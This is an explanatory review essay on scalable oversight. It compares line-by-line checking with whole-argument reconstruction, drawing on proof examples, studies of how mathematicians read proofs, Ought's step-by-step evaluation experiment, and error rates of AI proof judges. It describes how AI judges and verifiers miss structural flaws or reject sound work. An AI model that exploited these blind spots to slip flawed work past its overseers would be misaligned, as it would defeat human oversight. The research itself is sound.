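# Line-by-line critique and whole-argument reconstruction in AI oversight

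## How can an argument fail when every line looks right?

Scalable oversight is the part of AI safety research that looks for ways to supervise AI work that the supervisor could not fully check unaided. Amodei and colleagues (2016) described the problem as making good use of limited human oversight when training a model. Bowman and colleagues (2022) described it as supervising systems that may outperform people at most of the skills a task requires. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026), which quotes both definitions, found no documented case of a leading AI company using such methods in production.

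An overseer often has to decide whether to rely on the conclusion of a long piece of work, such as a proof, a research paper or a plan with many steps. *Efficient Scalable Oversight via Rewinding* (2026) warns that as developers train models on harder tasks, they may lose the ability to verify the outputs efficiently. Volume adds to the difficulty. On October 6, 2026, OpenAI posted 722 mathematical manuscripts on 372 problems, all produced by an internal model, and it withdrew three of them the next day, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). In *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research*, Liu (2026) reports that about half were unverified at release and argues that verification is now the demanding step. OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) also notes, about an earlier set of research-level problems,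 that it is hard to establish that a proof is correct without expert review.

Two roles recur in this research. A critic is a model that points out flaws in a piece of work. A judge is the person or model that gives the verdict after reading the work and any critiques. Sometimes there is only a judge. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) notes that in ordinary use the overseer is often one person deciding whether to accept one model's answer. *LLM Wardens* (2026) mentions two more elaborate arrangements, one in which two strong models argue opposite sides before a weaker judge, and another in which developers train a model to criticize other models' output.

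A reviewer can read an argument in two ways. A local check tests one sentence or step, alone or against the few lines around it, such as whether a sum is correct or whether a line follows from the one above. Reconstruction means stating the argument's conclusion, its premises (including unstated ones) and which parts support which, before judging it. The distinction matters because arguments go wrong in different places. A local error is a mistake visible within one step, such as a wrong sum or a misquoted figure. A structural flaw is a failure in how the parts support the conclusion, and an argument can have one even when its supporting steps contain no local errors.

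### A proof with a missing case

Consider the claim that n² ≥ 2n for every integer n, with this proof:

1. Suppose n ≥ 2. Then n is positive, so multiplying both sides by n preserves the inequality and gives n² ≥ 2n.
2. Suppose n ≤ 0. Then 2n ≤ 0, while n² ≥ 0 because a square is never negative. So n² ≥ 0 ≥ 2n.
3. Therefore n² ≥ 2n for every integer n.

Lines 1 and 2 are both correct, but the claim is false because at n = 1 the left side is 1 and the right side is 2. It holds for every other integer, since n² − 2n = n(n − 2) is negative only when n is strictly between 0 and 2.

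A reader who checks whether the two ranges, n ≥ 2 and n ≤ 0, cover "every integer" will see in a few seconds that n = 1 is missing. This takes no more attention than checking line 1 properly. A careful reader of line 1 will ask whether multiplying by n could reverse the inequality, which is the right question about that line but doesn't reveal the missing case.

In a proof this short, a local check may well find the error too. Line 3 comes right after the two cases, so anyone who checks it against the lines around it makes the necessary comparison, and anyone who tries a few small numbers will come to 1. But suppose the first case is on page 6, the second on page 31 and the conclusion in the abstract. A reader can then check every step against the lines near it without ever considering both cases and the conclusion together. Reading each line more slowly doesn't help, because the reader is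 still comparing it only with nearby lines.

A judge can also compare an argument with the wrong thing. *AI has its own style in mathematical proving* (2026) describes an AI judge that flagged 29 items in AI-written proofs as errors. Two experts with mathematical training confirmed 26 of them, and the other three were false positives. The judge had compared the proofs with a longer one by Heath, which also treats the case of a cube, and had reported that case as missing even though the statement to be proved did not require it.

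Reconstruction can fail too, by missing a false line. Suppose the author corrects the claim to "every integer except 1", but now argues in line 1 that n² ≥ 3n whenever n ≥ 2, and hence n² ≥ 2n. The cases match the conclusion exactly, and a reader who checks only that will accept the proof. But line 1 is false, because n = 2 gives 4 ≥ 6.

### Kinds of structural flaw

An omitted case is only one way for sound parts to fall short of a conclusion. The main ones are these:

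- Omitted case: a proof about triangles deals with the acute ones and the obtuse ones, and concludes that the result holds for all triangles.
- Unstated false premise: a travel plan gets a family to the airport by train in an hour, provided that the trains run on Sundays, which they do not.
- Conclusion wider than the evidence: a trial in healthy adults under forty finds a drug safe, and the researchers recommend it for adults of every age.
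- A different problem solved than the one posed: a consultant whose client wants fewer accidents shows how to make accidents cheaper.
- Parts that are each sound but incompatible: one chapter of a budget spends the reserve on staff and another spends the same reserve on equipment.
- Circular reasoning: a historian dates a letter by its seal, and the seal by the letter.

Several of these failures turn up regularly in AI-written mathematics. In *ProofCouncil* (2026), the people who had posed a set of open problems assessed 21 of an AI agent's outputs and judged two to be correct solutions to easier versions of the stated problems. *Magenta* (2026) examines a small model's 14 mathematical errors on a 2026 competition. Four came from misreading or miscopying the problem, such as solving it for N = 1000 instead of N = 10000, and three came from arithmetic, algebra or counting. Fourteen errors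 is a small sample, and figures of this kind show how often a model makes a mistake but don't measure how often a reviewer notices it.

People also leave out cases. *KAPPA* (2026) describes a system that checks the proofs in statistics papers with language-model agents and the formal proof checker Lean. One published proof the system examined concludes that a quantity lies strictly between 0 and 1, but the theorem allows a parameter λ to equal 1, and in that case the quantity is 0.

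There is no standard way to classify such errors. *AdvancedMathBench* (2026), a benchmark for writing and checking proofs, counts the omission of a necessary case or boundary condition as a "structural error", separate from local calculation mistakes. *LeanPRM* (2026) lists a missing case alongside a false algebraic manipulation. *ComBench* (2026) has separate categories for addressing a different statement, for incomplete case analysis, and for proofs that make real progress but never establish the final implication. Error counts from different benchmarks are therefore not directly comparable.

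### Counterexamples to a step and to the theorem

The philosopher of mathematics Imre Lakatos drew a closely related distinction decades before any of this work. His *Proofs and Refutations (I)* (1963) stages a classroom discussion of Euler's formula for polyhedra, V − E + F = 2, where V, E and F are the numbers of vertices, edges and faces. For example, a cube has 8 vertices, 12 edges and 6 faces, and 8 − 12 + 6 = 2.

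The teacher offers a proof that goes back to Cauchy in 1811. The teacher imagines the polyhedron as a hollow rubber surface, cuts out one face and stretches the rest flat. Since one face is gone, the proof now has to show that V − E + F = 1 for the flat network. Next, the teacher draws diagonals until every face is a triangle. Each diagonal adds one edge and one face, so the total stays the same. Finally, the teacher removes the triangles one at a time. Each removal takes away either one face and one edge, or one face, two edges and one vertex, so the total still doesn't change. For the last triangle, V − E + F = 3 − 3 + 1 = 1.

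A pupil called Gamma objects to the last step. Removing a triangle from the middle of the network removes a face but no edge or vertex, so V − E + F drops by one. The step is therefore false as stated, even for the cube, although Euler's formula still holds for the cube. Lakatos calls such an example a local counterexample, meaning that it refutes a lemma (an intermediate statement in the proof) without necessarily refuting the theorem. Another pupil, Alpha, supplies a global counterexample, which refutes the theorem itself. It is a solid cube with a smaller cubical hollow inside it, for which V − E + F = 16 − 24 + 12 = 4. This example also refutes the first step, because the surface will not stretch flat after a face is removed.

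Gamma's objection shows why a conclusion can still hold despite a local error. The conclusion may have other support, or the faulty step may be stronger than the argument needs. In the altered proof above, n² ≥ 3n is false, but the weaker n² ≥ 2n is true and is enough. The importance of an error depends first on whether the step is essential, meaning that the conclusion no longer follows without it (many papers call such a step "load-bearing"), and then on whether anyone can repair it. Repair may be slow. The teacher first tries removing only triangles on the boundary, but Gamma gives a second example where this fails. The teacher then claims only that some suitable order of removal exists, and Lakatos credits the first proof of that claim, for the polyhedra in question, to a 1941 paper.

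Some mistakes can be corrected without changing a paper's main conclusions, but even a local error can invalidate a whole argument. Liu reports that OSVerify, a checking system that Liu helped to develop, found a nontrivial mistake in each of eleven OpenAI preprints. Experts confirmed the mistakes, and the main conclusions survived revision. In October, OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts. According to Retraction Watch, a single sign error invalidated an argument in one of them and the construction on which the other two depended.

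Structural flaws also vary in seriousness. *Long-horizon autoformalization of a core theorem underlying MIP* = RE* (2026) describes translating a published proof from quantum complexity theory into Lean. A misprint gave one condition as k ≥ md, but a later stage of the proof needs k ≥ 400md. Nothing near the printed condition shows that it is too weak, so a reader has to compare it with what the later stage requires. Correcting the condition did not change the theorem's final conclusion.

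The closest parallel to the missing n = 1 case comes later in Lakatos's dialogue, after the class has built the first two steps of the proof into the theorem as conditions. The polyhedron must stretch flat once a face is removed, and any diagonal must cut its face in two. Gamma then brings in a cylinder, with 3 faces, 2 edges and no vertices, so that V − E + F = 1. The cylinder stretches flat once its bottom is removed. It has no vertices and therefore no diagonals, so no diagonal can violate the second condition. The cylinder refutes the theorem without contradicting any of the stated lemmas. Alpha replies that everyone had understood each face to have at least one diagonal, and Lakatos calls such an assumption a hidden lemma. The philosopher Gregory Currie generalizes that if a global counterexample refutes no stated premise, the proof needs an unstated premise, which the counterexample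 refutes.

The rule, applied to the proof about n², gives the premise "every integer is either at least 2 or at most 0", which is false because 1 is neither. An omitted case is therefore also an unstated false premise. If the proof had included this premise as its own line, an ordinary local check would have caught it. Whether a flaw counts as local or structural thus depends partly on how much of the argument is written down.

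*KAPPA* contains a modern counterpart to the cylinder. The system built a counterexample to a published proposition on comparing forecasts, using only a fair coin and a lag of two periods. An auditor confirmed that the example satisfies every printed hypothesis, including the earlier result the proof relies on. The proposition is probably true for a lag of one period, but the printed proof does not establish this.

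Writing down what an author left unsaid involves some guesswork. Gamma complains that Alpha never held the assumption about diagonals and invented it when the cylinder appeared. A reviewer who reconstructs an argument also risks rescuing a bad one with a premise its author never had in mind, or condemning a good one for a premise it does not need.

To test whether reviewers, human or AI, miss structural flaws more often than local errors, researchers have to compare flaws of equal importance. If a reviewer catches a fatal sign error and overlooks a harmless mismatch between two sections, the reviewer may simply have been looking for what mattered. Individual cases don't settle the question either. Liu describes an early draft of a proof of the Manin constant conjecture, a problem in number theory, in which twelve rounds of checks by Claude and Codex models found nothing wrong before OSVerify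 found an error affecting three places. This is good evidence that AI reviewers can overlook an error repeatedly, but one error isn't enough to calculate how often they miss each kind. Researchers can measure those rates by planting errors of both kinds in the same sort of work, matched for the damage they do to the conclusion. They also need to count false positives, because a reviewer who objects to everything will catch every planted error.

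## How well do human readers and reviewers find structural flaws?

Much of what is known about how people check arguments comes from mathematics education. Researchers have interviewed mathematicians about how they read proofs, asked students and experts to judge short proofs, and tracked readers' eye movements. They seldom set out to compare how well people find local errors and structural flaws, so making that comparison requires examining the proofs they used.

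### Seven kinds of understanding

A reader can follow every line of a proof and still not grasp how it works. *An assessment model for proof comprehension in undergraduate mathematics* (Mejia-Ramos, Fuller, Weber and colleagues, 2012) therefore proposes testing seven kinds of understanding. The University of Edinburgh's teaching page *Proof comprehension questions* groups three of them as local and four as holistic. The questions below illustrate each kind with the faulty proof that n² ≥ 2n for every integer n, which covers n ≥ 2 and n ≤ 0 but omits n = 1.

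| Kind of understanding | Group | Sample question |
|---|---|---|
| Meaning of terms and statements | Local | Which numbers does "every integer" include? |
| Logical status of statements and proof framework | Local | Is "n ≥ 2" in line 1 an assumption or a result? |
| Justification of claims | Local | Why does multiplying by n preserve the inequality? |
| Summary of the main ideas | Holistic | How does the proof work, in one sentence? |
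| Modular structure | Holistic | Which integers does each case cover, and do the cases together cover the claim? |
| Transfer of the method | Holistic | For which integers would a similar argument show that n² ≥ 3n? |
| Illustration with examples | Holistic | What happens if you follow the proof for n = 5, and then for n = 1? |

A student could answer all three local questions correctly and still believe the proof is valid. The questions about modular structure and examples lead directly to the gap. A holistic question doesn't always help, because a student could answer "It splits the integers into two cases and checks each", which fairly summarizes what the proof tries to do but repeats its mistake.

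Comprehension tests usually assume that the proof is correct, whereas a reviewer has to check whether it is. This difference may matter less than expected. In *Reading proofs for validation and comprehension*, Panse, Alcock and Inglis (2018) asked experts and novices to read one proof to understand it and another to judge its validity. Their eye movements hardly differed between the two tasks, but that doesn't guarantee that someone reading to understand would also notice an error.

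### Zooming in and zooming out

Weber and Mejia-Ramos (2011), in *Why and how mathematicians read proofs*, interviewed nine professors at a large American research university. From these interviews, an earlier study of eight other mathematicians and the philosophical literature, they identified three ways of reading a proof. Mathematicians may trust it because a good journal published it, check it line by line ("zooming in"), or divide it into large pieces and ask whether those pieces would together prove the theorem ("zooming out"). Zooming in is close to a series of local checks, and zooming out is a rough form of reconstruction.

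Line-by-line checking is less reliable for long proofs because small doubts about each step accumulate. Weber and Mejia-Ramos suggest that a reader implicitly assigns a probability to each inference, and that the proof's probability of being valid is the product of these. If a reader is 99% sure of each step in a fifty-step proof, and errors are independent, the chance that every step is valid is only about 60%. The reader can examine doubtful steps more closely, perhaps by working out a short proof of each, but in practice mathematicians often try an example instead. All nine professors said that examples increase their confidence in a proof.

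One professor described using a different procedure, even when refereeing. The professor first considers whether the theorem is likely to be true and what a proof would have to show, then finds the proof's main idea and asks whether it would work. If it would, the details are probably fine too, so the professor doesn't always check them.

Weber and Mejia-Ramos conjecture that mathematicians are much better at judging high-level arguments than logical details. This would explain why most published theorems are true even though some writers they cite estimate that half of published proofs contain logical errors. If the conjecture is right, expert readers should catch structural flaws and miss local errors, which is the reverse of the usual worry about reviewers.

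In 2011, the evidence was mostly what mathematicians said about themselves. Two of the nine professors said they never read published proofs to check correctness, because they assume that a proof in a journal is right.

### Verdicts on six short proofs

Inglis and Alcock (2012), in *Expert and Novice Approaches to Reading Mathematical Proofs*, showed six short proofs on a screen to 18 first-year undergraduates and 12 research mathematicians at Loughborough University. The participants had no time limit and marked each proof valid or invalid, while cameras under the screen recorded where they looked. The first four proofs were attempts at the same theorem, that if n² is divisible by 3 then so is n.

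| Proof | What it does | Mathematicians who accepted it (of 12) | Students who accepted it (of 18) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Makes several errors of algebra and logic | 0 | 9 |
| 2 | Argues by contradiction, in two cases | 7 | 11 |
| 3 | Goes from n² = 3x straight to "3 divides n" | 5 | 4 |
| 4 | Assumes what it should prove | 0 | 11 |
| 5 | Derives the integral of 1/x by taking a limit | 6 | 11 |
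| 6 | Relies on one false statement about primes | 0 | 8 |

Proofs 1, 4 and 6 contain clear mistakes. The mathematicians rejected them in all 36 verdicts, while the students accepted them in 28 of 54, about what guessing would produce. Students in earlier studies had done no better.

Proofs 4 and 6 come close to providing the relevant comparison. Proof 4 has a structural flaw because its argument is circular. It starts with a positive integer n whose square is a multiple of 3, and its second line sets n = 3m, which assumes the theorem's conclusion that n is a multiple of 3. The algebra that follows shows only the converse, that the square of a multiple of 3 is a multiple of 3.

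Proof 6 is meant to show that infinitely many primes leave remainder 1 when divided by 4. It starts from the assumption that there are only finitely many such primes. Their product plus 4 is a number a that also leaves remainder 1. The next step is the claim that every number leaving remainder 1 has a prime factor that leaves remainder 1. None of the primes in the product divides a, so this would be a contradiction. The claim is false, because 9 leaves remainder 1 and its only prime factor is 3. The proof also depends on this claim. If 5 were the only prime of the required kind, a would be 5 + 4 = 9, and no contradiction would follow.

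Each flaw invalidates a proof of a true theorem, so the two are roughly equal in importance. Eleven students accepted the circular proof and eight accepted the one with the false line. We would expect a difference in this direction if structural flaws were harder to see, but it is only three students, with one proof of each kind. The proofs also differ in subject and difficulty. The circular proof, Proof 4, has a local error too. It concludes that m is a multiple of 3, which is false for n = 3 and m = 1, and some of the seven students who rejected the proof may have noticed only that. The mathematicians made no mistakes on either proof, so we can't tell from their verdicts which kind of flaw is harder for experts to find.

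The mathematicians disagreed about the other three proofs. In Proof 3, the step relies on 3 being prime, but the proof doesn't say so. The same step would fail for 4, since 2² is a multiple of 4 but 2 is not. In Proof 5, one mathematician could not tell how the author defined the exponential function and the logarithm, and worried about the order in which the proof used them. Another thought the proof was probably valid but objected to the number of hidden assumptions. Both were asking about unstated premises, which is part of reconstruction.

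Inglis and Alcock offer two explanations for the split. Some mathematicians may have missed problems that others saw, or the mathematicians may have had different standards for how much an author can leave unsaid. If standards differ, experts will sometimes disagree about whether an argument has a structural flaw such as a missing premise, which leaves no agreed answer for scoring reviewers. A false statement like the one in Proof 6 is easier to score because the number 9 is a counterexample.

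### What the experts' eyes did

The mathematicians in the Loughborough experiment differed from the students mainly in how they read neighbouring lines. They moved their eyes between lines 78.8 times per proof on average, compared with 53.3 for the students, and most of the extra movements were between consecutive lines. Inglis and Alcock found no significant difference between the groups for jumps of two lines or for jumps of three or more.

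They then counted how often readers of Proof 6 went from a line back to the previous one and then returned. A reader might do this to work out why the second line follows from the first. Mathematicians made 14.9 more of these movements where a step needed a reason than where it did not, while students made 5.0 more. Students also spent 55% of their reading time on formulae, compared with 45% for mathematicians, although much of a proof's logic is in the words.

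On this evidence, the experts were better at local checking. They put more work into connecting each line with the one before it, and showed no sign of moving around the proof more widely. Local checking was still enough to expose the circular argument in Proof 4, because the assumption and the unjustified conclusion are in adjacent lines.

Eye movements are also an incomplete record of thought. A reader can remember a whole nine-line proof while looking at one line, so the absence of long jumps doesn't prove that the mathematicians ignored the overall structure. Inglis and Alcock note that their proofs may have been too simple to require zooming out.

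### Do mathematicians skim first?

Several of the eight mathematicians in Weber's earlier study said they read through a proof quickly for the overall argument, then go back for the details. Readers who do this should look at the last line early. In the Loughborough recordings, mathematicians first looked at the last line after 50% of their reading time on average, and students after 66%. The figures were almost the same for Proof 2, which has two cases and so more structure to survey. One mathematician said afterwards that she usually scans a proof before reading it line by line, but her recorded eye movements showed no such scan.

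Weber and Mejia-Ramos (2013) reanalysed the recordings and concluded the opposite, that mathematicians frequently skim first. They objected that an average over several proofs hides differences between them, because a mathematician who skims one proof and reads another slowly will appear to do neither. They treated each reading of each proof separately, and concluded that on Proof 5 half of the mathematicians had finished a first read-through within the first 30% of their time. Inglis and Alcock (2013) replied in *Skimming*.

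Inglis and Alcock accept that averages can hide variation, but argue that one early glance at the last line is poor evidence of a skim, because a blink or head movement can produce it. In one recording of Proof 5, the mathematician's gaze landed on the last line after 0.6% of the reading time and did not return there until 51%. In between, the mathematician worked through the proof roughly in order. From the full plots for all twelve mathematicians, Inglis and Alcock estimate that the fastest first read-through of Proof 5 took around 30% of the reading time, which is too slow to call a skim. Their argument is stronger on this point, because the full path of a reader's gaze is better evidence than the time of a single fixation.

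The remaining objection was that the proofs were too short. To address it, Inglis and Alcock (2018), in *Watching Mathematicians Read Mathematics*, asked ten mathematicians to bring research papers they already planned to read. The papers ran from 4 to 53 pages, and the sessions lasted 17 to 65 minutes. Each mathematician read as if preparing a short published summary of the paper. Inglis and Alcock counted a reading as a skim if, with stray glances smoothed out, the reader's attention reached the last third of the paper in the first third of the time. None of the ten skimmed by this definition. Five read more or less straight through, and three read in order and then reread certain sections. The other two were harder to classify, partly because one got stuck after the introduction and the other spent much of the time taking notes.

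In *Why and how mathematicians read proofs*, Mejia-Ramos and Weber (2014) report contrary evidence from a survey of 118 mathematicians at leading American departments. According to Inglis and Alcock, 92% agreed that when reading a proof in a respected journal they often skim it for the main ideas before reading line by line. If 92% of mathematicians skimmed every time, the chance of finding no skims among ten would be about one in a hundred billion. But the survey asked only whether skimming was "not uncommon", so the two results conflict less sharply than that probability implies.

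The 2018 recordings are good evidence that mathematicians don't go quickly to the end of a paper before reading it properly, but weaker evidence that they neglect structure. A research paper normally begins with an abstract and an introduction that set out the main results, so someone who starts at page one gets an outline without skipping anything. The participants also had to page through the paper in sequence, which made jumping ahead a little less convenient than it is on paper. Inglis and Alcock also suggest that the whole session of up to an hour may have been what mathematicians mean by a skim, and that line-by-line reading may come later or not at all.

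None of these studies tested whether people who skim find more structural flaws. That question matters more to an overseer than the order of reading. A reviewer can reconstruct an argument after reading it line by line, and a quick first look may show only how the author says the parts fit together.

### Teaching readers to explain

Reading habits can change with little instruction. Hodds, Alcock and Inglis (2014), in *Self-explanation training improves proof comprehension*, gave undergraduates a short booklet on how to explain a proof to themselves. According to Loughborough University, the booklet teaches students to question whether they understand each statement and to relate the statements to each other and to what they already know. It distinguishes this from paraphrasing a line or remarking that it makes sense.

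In the first of three experiments, trained students gave better explanations and scored an average of 0.95 standard deviations higher than untrained students on a comprehension test. If scores follow a normal distribution, the average trained student did better than about 83% of the untrained ones. In the second, trained students moved their attention around the proof more often. In the third, 15 minutes of self-study during a lecture led to a lasting improvement in comprehension. The gain doesn't seem to come simply from reading for longer. In *Mathematical Proofs 101*, a review of the research, van Bommel (2018) notes that trained students did not spend significantly more time reading.

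The training combines local checking with some reconstruction. Students go through the proof line by line, but they have to connect each line with earlier ones, sometimes from much earlier in the proof. The trial supports the idea that this kind of reading helps a reviewer, but it measured how well students understood proofs and didn't test whether the training helps them find flaws.

Giving readers a proof's structure ready-made has had mixed results. Van Bommel describes a study by Fuller and colleagues in which students read proofs rearranged into levels, with the main ideas at the top and the details below. The students discussed the key ideas better but did slightly worse on other aspects of comprehension, perhaps because the layout separates claims from their support. An earlier project, e-Proofs, used annotated videos to link statements to their premises. *Explorable Proofs* (Kambhamettu,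 Crichton and colleagues, 2026) reports that students liked the videos but their comprehension did not measurably improve.

Kambhamettu and colleagues had more success with an interactive version. Readers can click on a statement to see which earlier steps it depends on, and try the proof on numbers they choose. In a study with 16 participants, readers who used these features answered comprehension questions more correctly and in more detail than readers who had the written proof and a chatbot. The system offers both features together, so the result doesn't show which of them helped.

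### From readers to reviewers

A reviewer has to report a flaw as well as notice it. Zerr and Zerr studied this in a mathematics course where students reviewed each other's proofs every week, and van Bommel summarizes the results. Of 105 rounds of review, 52 began with an incorrect proof. Reviewers judged 38% of these proofs correct and fully dealt with the problems in 35%. In the remaining quarter or so of cases, they apparently saw that something was wrong but didn't deal with all of it. Scoring reviewers on whether they called a proof invalid would therefore give them more credit than scoring them on how many flaws they identified.

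The other 53 proofs were correct, and there were only two cases in which a reviewer suggested a change that would have made the proof wrong. These students were much more likely to miss a real error than to introduce a new one. The number of false positives could be higher, because a reviewer can object to a sound step without proposing a harmful correction.

For short proofs, the human baseline depends heavily on the reader. The Loughborough mathematicians accepted none of the clearly faulty proofs, and the students accepted about half. An AI reviewer that only matched the students would be of little use to an overseer. Even if it matched the mathematicians, that would show its ability only on arguments that fit on a single screen.

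These figures don't carry over to journal peer review, where experts read much longer work and the conclusions usually rest on data. Baxt and colleagues (1998), Godlee and colleagues (1998) and Schroter and colleagues (2008) tested peer review directly by giving medical journal reviewers manuscripts with planted errors. Baxt and colleagues also asked whether reviewers noticed that the conclusions did not follow from the results, which is a structural flaw. But an overall detection rate doesn't separate such flaws from local errors.

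## Can an argument be judged one step at a time?

If an argument is too long for one person to check, an overseer could divide it among many people. Factored cognition is the hypothesis that hard intellectual tasks in general can be divided this way, with each person doing one small piece well without seeing the rest. Factored evaluation applies the idea to arguments. Each judge sees a single step, and a fixed rule combines the judges' answers into a verdict.

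Several proposals for scalable oversight depend on this hypothesis. In iterated amplification, a person answers a hard question by passing subquestions to copies of an AI model. Developers then train the next model to give the combined answers directly, and repeat the process with harder questions. In debate, two models dispute narrower and narrower parts of an argument until the judge has only one small part to assess. Both try to keep the person's task manageable however capable the models become. If some important questions can't be divided this way, the person's approval isn't a reliable guide for training models on them.

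Splitting a question into parts can also make a language model's stated reasoning match more closely how it reached its answer. *Question Decomposition Improves the Faithfulness of Model-Generated Reasoning* (2023) describes a method in which a model answers each subquestion in a fresh context, which makes it harder for the model to use irrelevant hints in the original question without mentioning them.

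### Ought's experiment with film reviews

The research organization Ought tested factored evaluation with human judges in *Evaluating Arguments One Step at a Time* (2020). In each trial, an expert read a whole review by the film critic Roger Ebert and wrote a claim about it, such as "The film takes a progressive stance on gender relations." The expert had to be at least 90% sure whether the claim was true or false, and Ought used the expert's judgment as the ground truth.

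The same expert then built a tree of evidence for the claim, whether the claim was true or false. A tree of depth 0 contained only the claim. At depth 1, quotes from the review supported the claim directly, and at depth 2 they supported subclaims, which supported the claim. A second expert, who had also read the review, added quotes meant to rebut each step.

Judges saw one step without the review or the rest of the tree. For a subclaim, they read the quotes for and against it and estimated how likely it was to be true. For the main claim, they assumed all the subclaims were true and estimated how likely the main claim was. At least four people judged each step, and Ought took a chosen percentile of their estimates. If the result for any step fell below a chosen threshold, the whole argument failed.

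Judges who saw only the claim guessed correctly for 20 of the 51 claims, no better than chance. The table shows the results when Ought chose the settings for each depth to accept as many true claims as possible while keeping more than 80% of accepted claims true.

| Depth | Evidence in the tree | False claims rejected | True claims rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | None | 26 of 26 | 23 of 25 |
| 1 | Quotes | 24 of 26 | 16 of 25 |
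| 2 | Subclaims and quotes | 24 of 25 | 14 of 24 |

At depth 2, the procedure rejected all but one of the false claims, but also 58% of the true ones. The settings were very strict. A step failed if its score, roughly the lowest probability any judge gave it, was below 23%. A typical tree had about four steps with seven or eight judgments each, so an argument had to pass around 32 judgments. When a step instead failed if the 25th percentile of its judgments was below 50%, the procedure accepted 9 of the 25 false claims and still rejected 12 of the 24 true ones.

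Ought examined each of those 21 errors. In eight of the nine false claims that passed, judges didn't notice that a key piece of evidence was missing, and eight of the nine also had a step that was too complex. One of these claims was that a reviewer was glad a film's political statement had spread around the world despite a ban in China. The subclaims covered the film's politics and the reviewer's excitement that the film was spreading. But the reviewer was excited about the spread of its artistic treatment of history, so the subclaims didn't support the conclusion. The second expert couldn't explain this gap because rebuttals had to be direct quotes, and no quote from the review stated what the argument lacked.

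Other errors came from context that did not fit in a short quote. One false claim described a group of characters as high-school activists, citing quotes that called them "kids" and "brats". The reviewer meant that they were immature adults, but the clues to their age were scattered through the review. Some true claims were rejected for the same reason, since a paragraph can make clear that a reviewer likes a film even though no single sentence says so. Mistakes by the experts who built the trees contributed to eight of the twelve wrongly rejected claims.

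Ought lists several reasons for caution. Its own employees wrote the claims and the trees and knew the purpose of the experiment. They chose the percentiles and thresholds after seeing the data, and many participants judged more than one step of the same tree. The results don't establish that depth 2 works better than depth 1, although the method would need to improve with depth to be useful for long arguments. Ought also didn't have a comparison group read whole trees, so we can't tell how many of the errors came from splitting up the arguments.

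### What it costs to let one step sink an argument

Rejecting an argument because of one bad step makes sense if every step is essential and the judges are nearly always right. But even small error rates add up over many steps. Suppose a judge wrongly rejects 5% of sound steps, and these mistakes are independent. A sound 20-step argument passes only if the judge accepts all 20 steps. The probability of that is 0.95^20 ≈ 0.36, so the judge rejects the argument about 64% of the time. For a sound 50-step argument, the rejection rate is about 92%. To wrongly reject only 5% of sound 20-step arguments, the judge could wrongly reject no more than about one sound step in 390.

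A judge may also reject a flawed argument because it mistakes a sound step for a flawed one. If one of 20 steps is flawed, and the judge catches 80% of flawed steps but wrongly rejects 5% of sound ones, the argument passes with probability 0.2 × 0.95^19 ≈ 0.08. The judge therefore rejects about 92% of these flawed arguments, but it also rejects 64% of sound 20-step arguments.

An overseer could be more lenient by accepting arguments with one rejected step, or by telling judges to reject a step only when they are more confident it is flawed. Suppose the second change lowers the share of sound steps that judges wrongly reject to 1%, and the share of flawed steps they catch to 50%.

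| Rule for a 20-step argument | Sound arguments rejected | Arguments with one flawed step accepted |
|---|---|---|
| One rejected step is enough | 64% | 8% |
| Two rejected steps needed | 26% | 45% |
| One is enough, but judges reject only when surer | 18% | 41% |

Having several people judge each step can reduce both kinds of error. If three independent judges with the original error rates vote on each step, sound arguments fail only about 14% of the time and flawed ones pass about 9% of the time. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025) takes voting much further, but uses it to carry out steps rather than judge them. The system gives a language model one step of a puzzle at a time and samples answers until one leads by a set number of votes. The required lead grows only logarithmically with the number of steps.

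But a majority vote helps only if each judge is right more often than not. If three judges each have a 30% chance of noticing a flaw, a majority will notice it only about 22% of the time. This may explain a result in *Pessimistic Verification for Open-Ended Math Questions* (Huang, Tang and colleagues, 2025). Majority voting barely improved a model's checking of competition proofs, whereas rejecting a proof if any check found an error worked steadily better as the number of checks grew.

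Huang and colleagues' best method checks the whole proof first, then smaller and smaller parts. With GPT-5-mini as the judge, it raised the share of flawed proofs caught from about 66% (inferred from the other reported scores) to 82%, but lowered the share of correct proofs accepted from 92% to 85%. They reviewed 20 of GPT-5-mini's supposedly wrong rejections and found critical errors that the human graders had missed in 10 of the proofs. They called only 4 of the objections nonsense, compared with 18 of 20 for a smaller model, Qwen3-30B-A3B. How often a strict rule rejects correct proofs therefore depends heavily on the judge.

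Older experiments show more directly how false positives accumulate. In *LLMs cannot find reasoning errors, but can correct them*, Tyen, Mansoor and colleagues (2023) asked GPT-4 to find the first mistake in written chains of reasoning. On one task, which involved matching brackets and took about 25 steps, GPT-4 accepted 98% of sound chains when it checked each chain as a whole, 79% when it gave a yes or no for every step, and 14% when it also wrote out its reasoning about every step. Independent false positives on about 1% of steps would be enough to produce the 79% figure, and about 8% would be enough to produce the 14% figure.

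GPT-4 also located more of the real mistakes this way, 41% and 44% compared with 7% for whole chains. The tradeoff was much better on a task with about five steps, tracking objects as people swap them. Reasoning about each step raised the share of mistakes located from 59% to 92% and barely changed the acceptance of sound chains. The judge saw all the earlier steps in these tests, so the results show the effect of asking more questions but not of hiding context.

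More recent systems still reject a good deal of sound work. Sun (2026), in *Evaluating Research-Level Math Proofs via Strict Step-Level Verification*, tested an AI agent that must justify every step before it accepts a proof. On 21 research-level proofs, it accepted none of the 10 invalid ones, while an ordinary check of the whole proof missed two. But it failed to verify 3 of the 11 valid proofs. In one of these, the agent would not assume that a certain group was linear, which specialists take for granted. Unstated premises caused these rejections, so asking the same model again might not remove them.

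In *When Is Proof-Step Verification Worth Its Cost?*, Gupta, Slivinski and colleagues (2026) evaluated a system that rewrites an answer as a series of steps and either certifies it or declines to. On a set of difficult science questions, certification raised the share of correct answers by 31 percentage points, but the system certified only 35% of attempts. It was right 88% of the time, compared with 83% at the same coverage for a simpler method that chose answers the model gave consistently. That difference was well within the margin of error, so much of the benefit may have come from answering only the easier questions.

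A strict rule can also make a technical fault look like a rejection. In *Viva La Vida*, Xu, Zheng and Han (2026) studied a system that accepted a proof only if three models all approved it, and counted a missing reply as a rejection. In 10 of 12 checks, at least one model returned an error or an unreadable answer, so the proof could not have passed, whatever its quality.

The rule also fails when the rejected step isn't essential. *DecMetrics* (2025) describes fact-checking systems that accept a claim only if a source supports every small fact within it. These systems can reject well-supported claims because of minor details that are hard to verify. Similarly, n² ≥ 2n was still true for n ≥ 2 even though the line n² ≥ 3n was false. A judge who sees only the false line can't know whether the argument needs it.

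### Can every problem be split?

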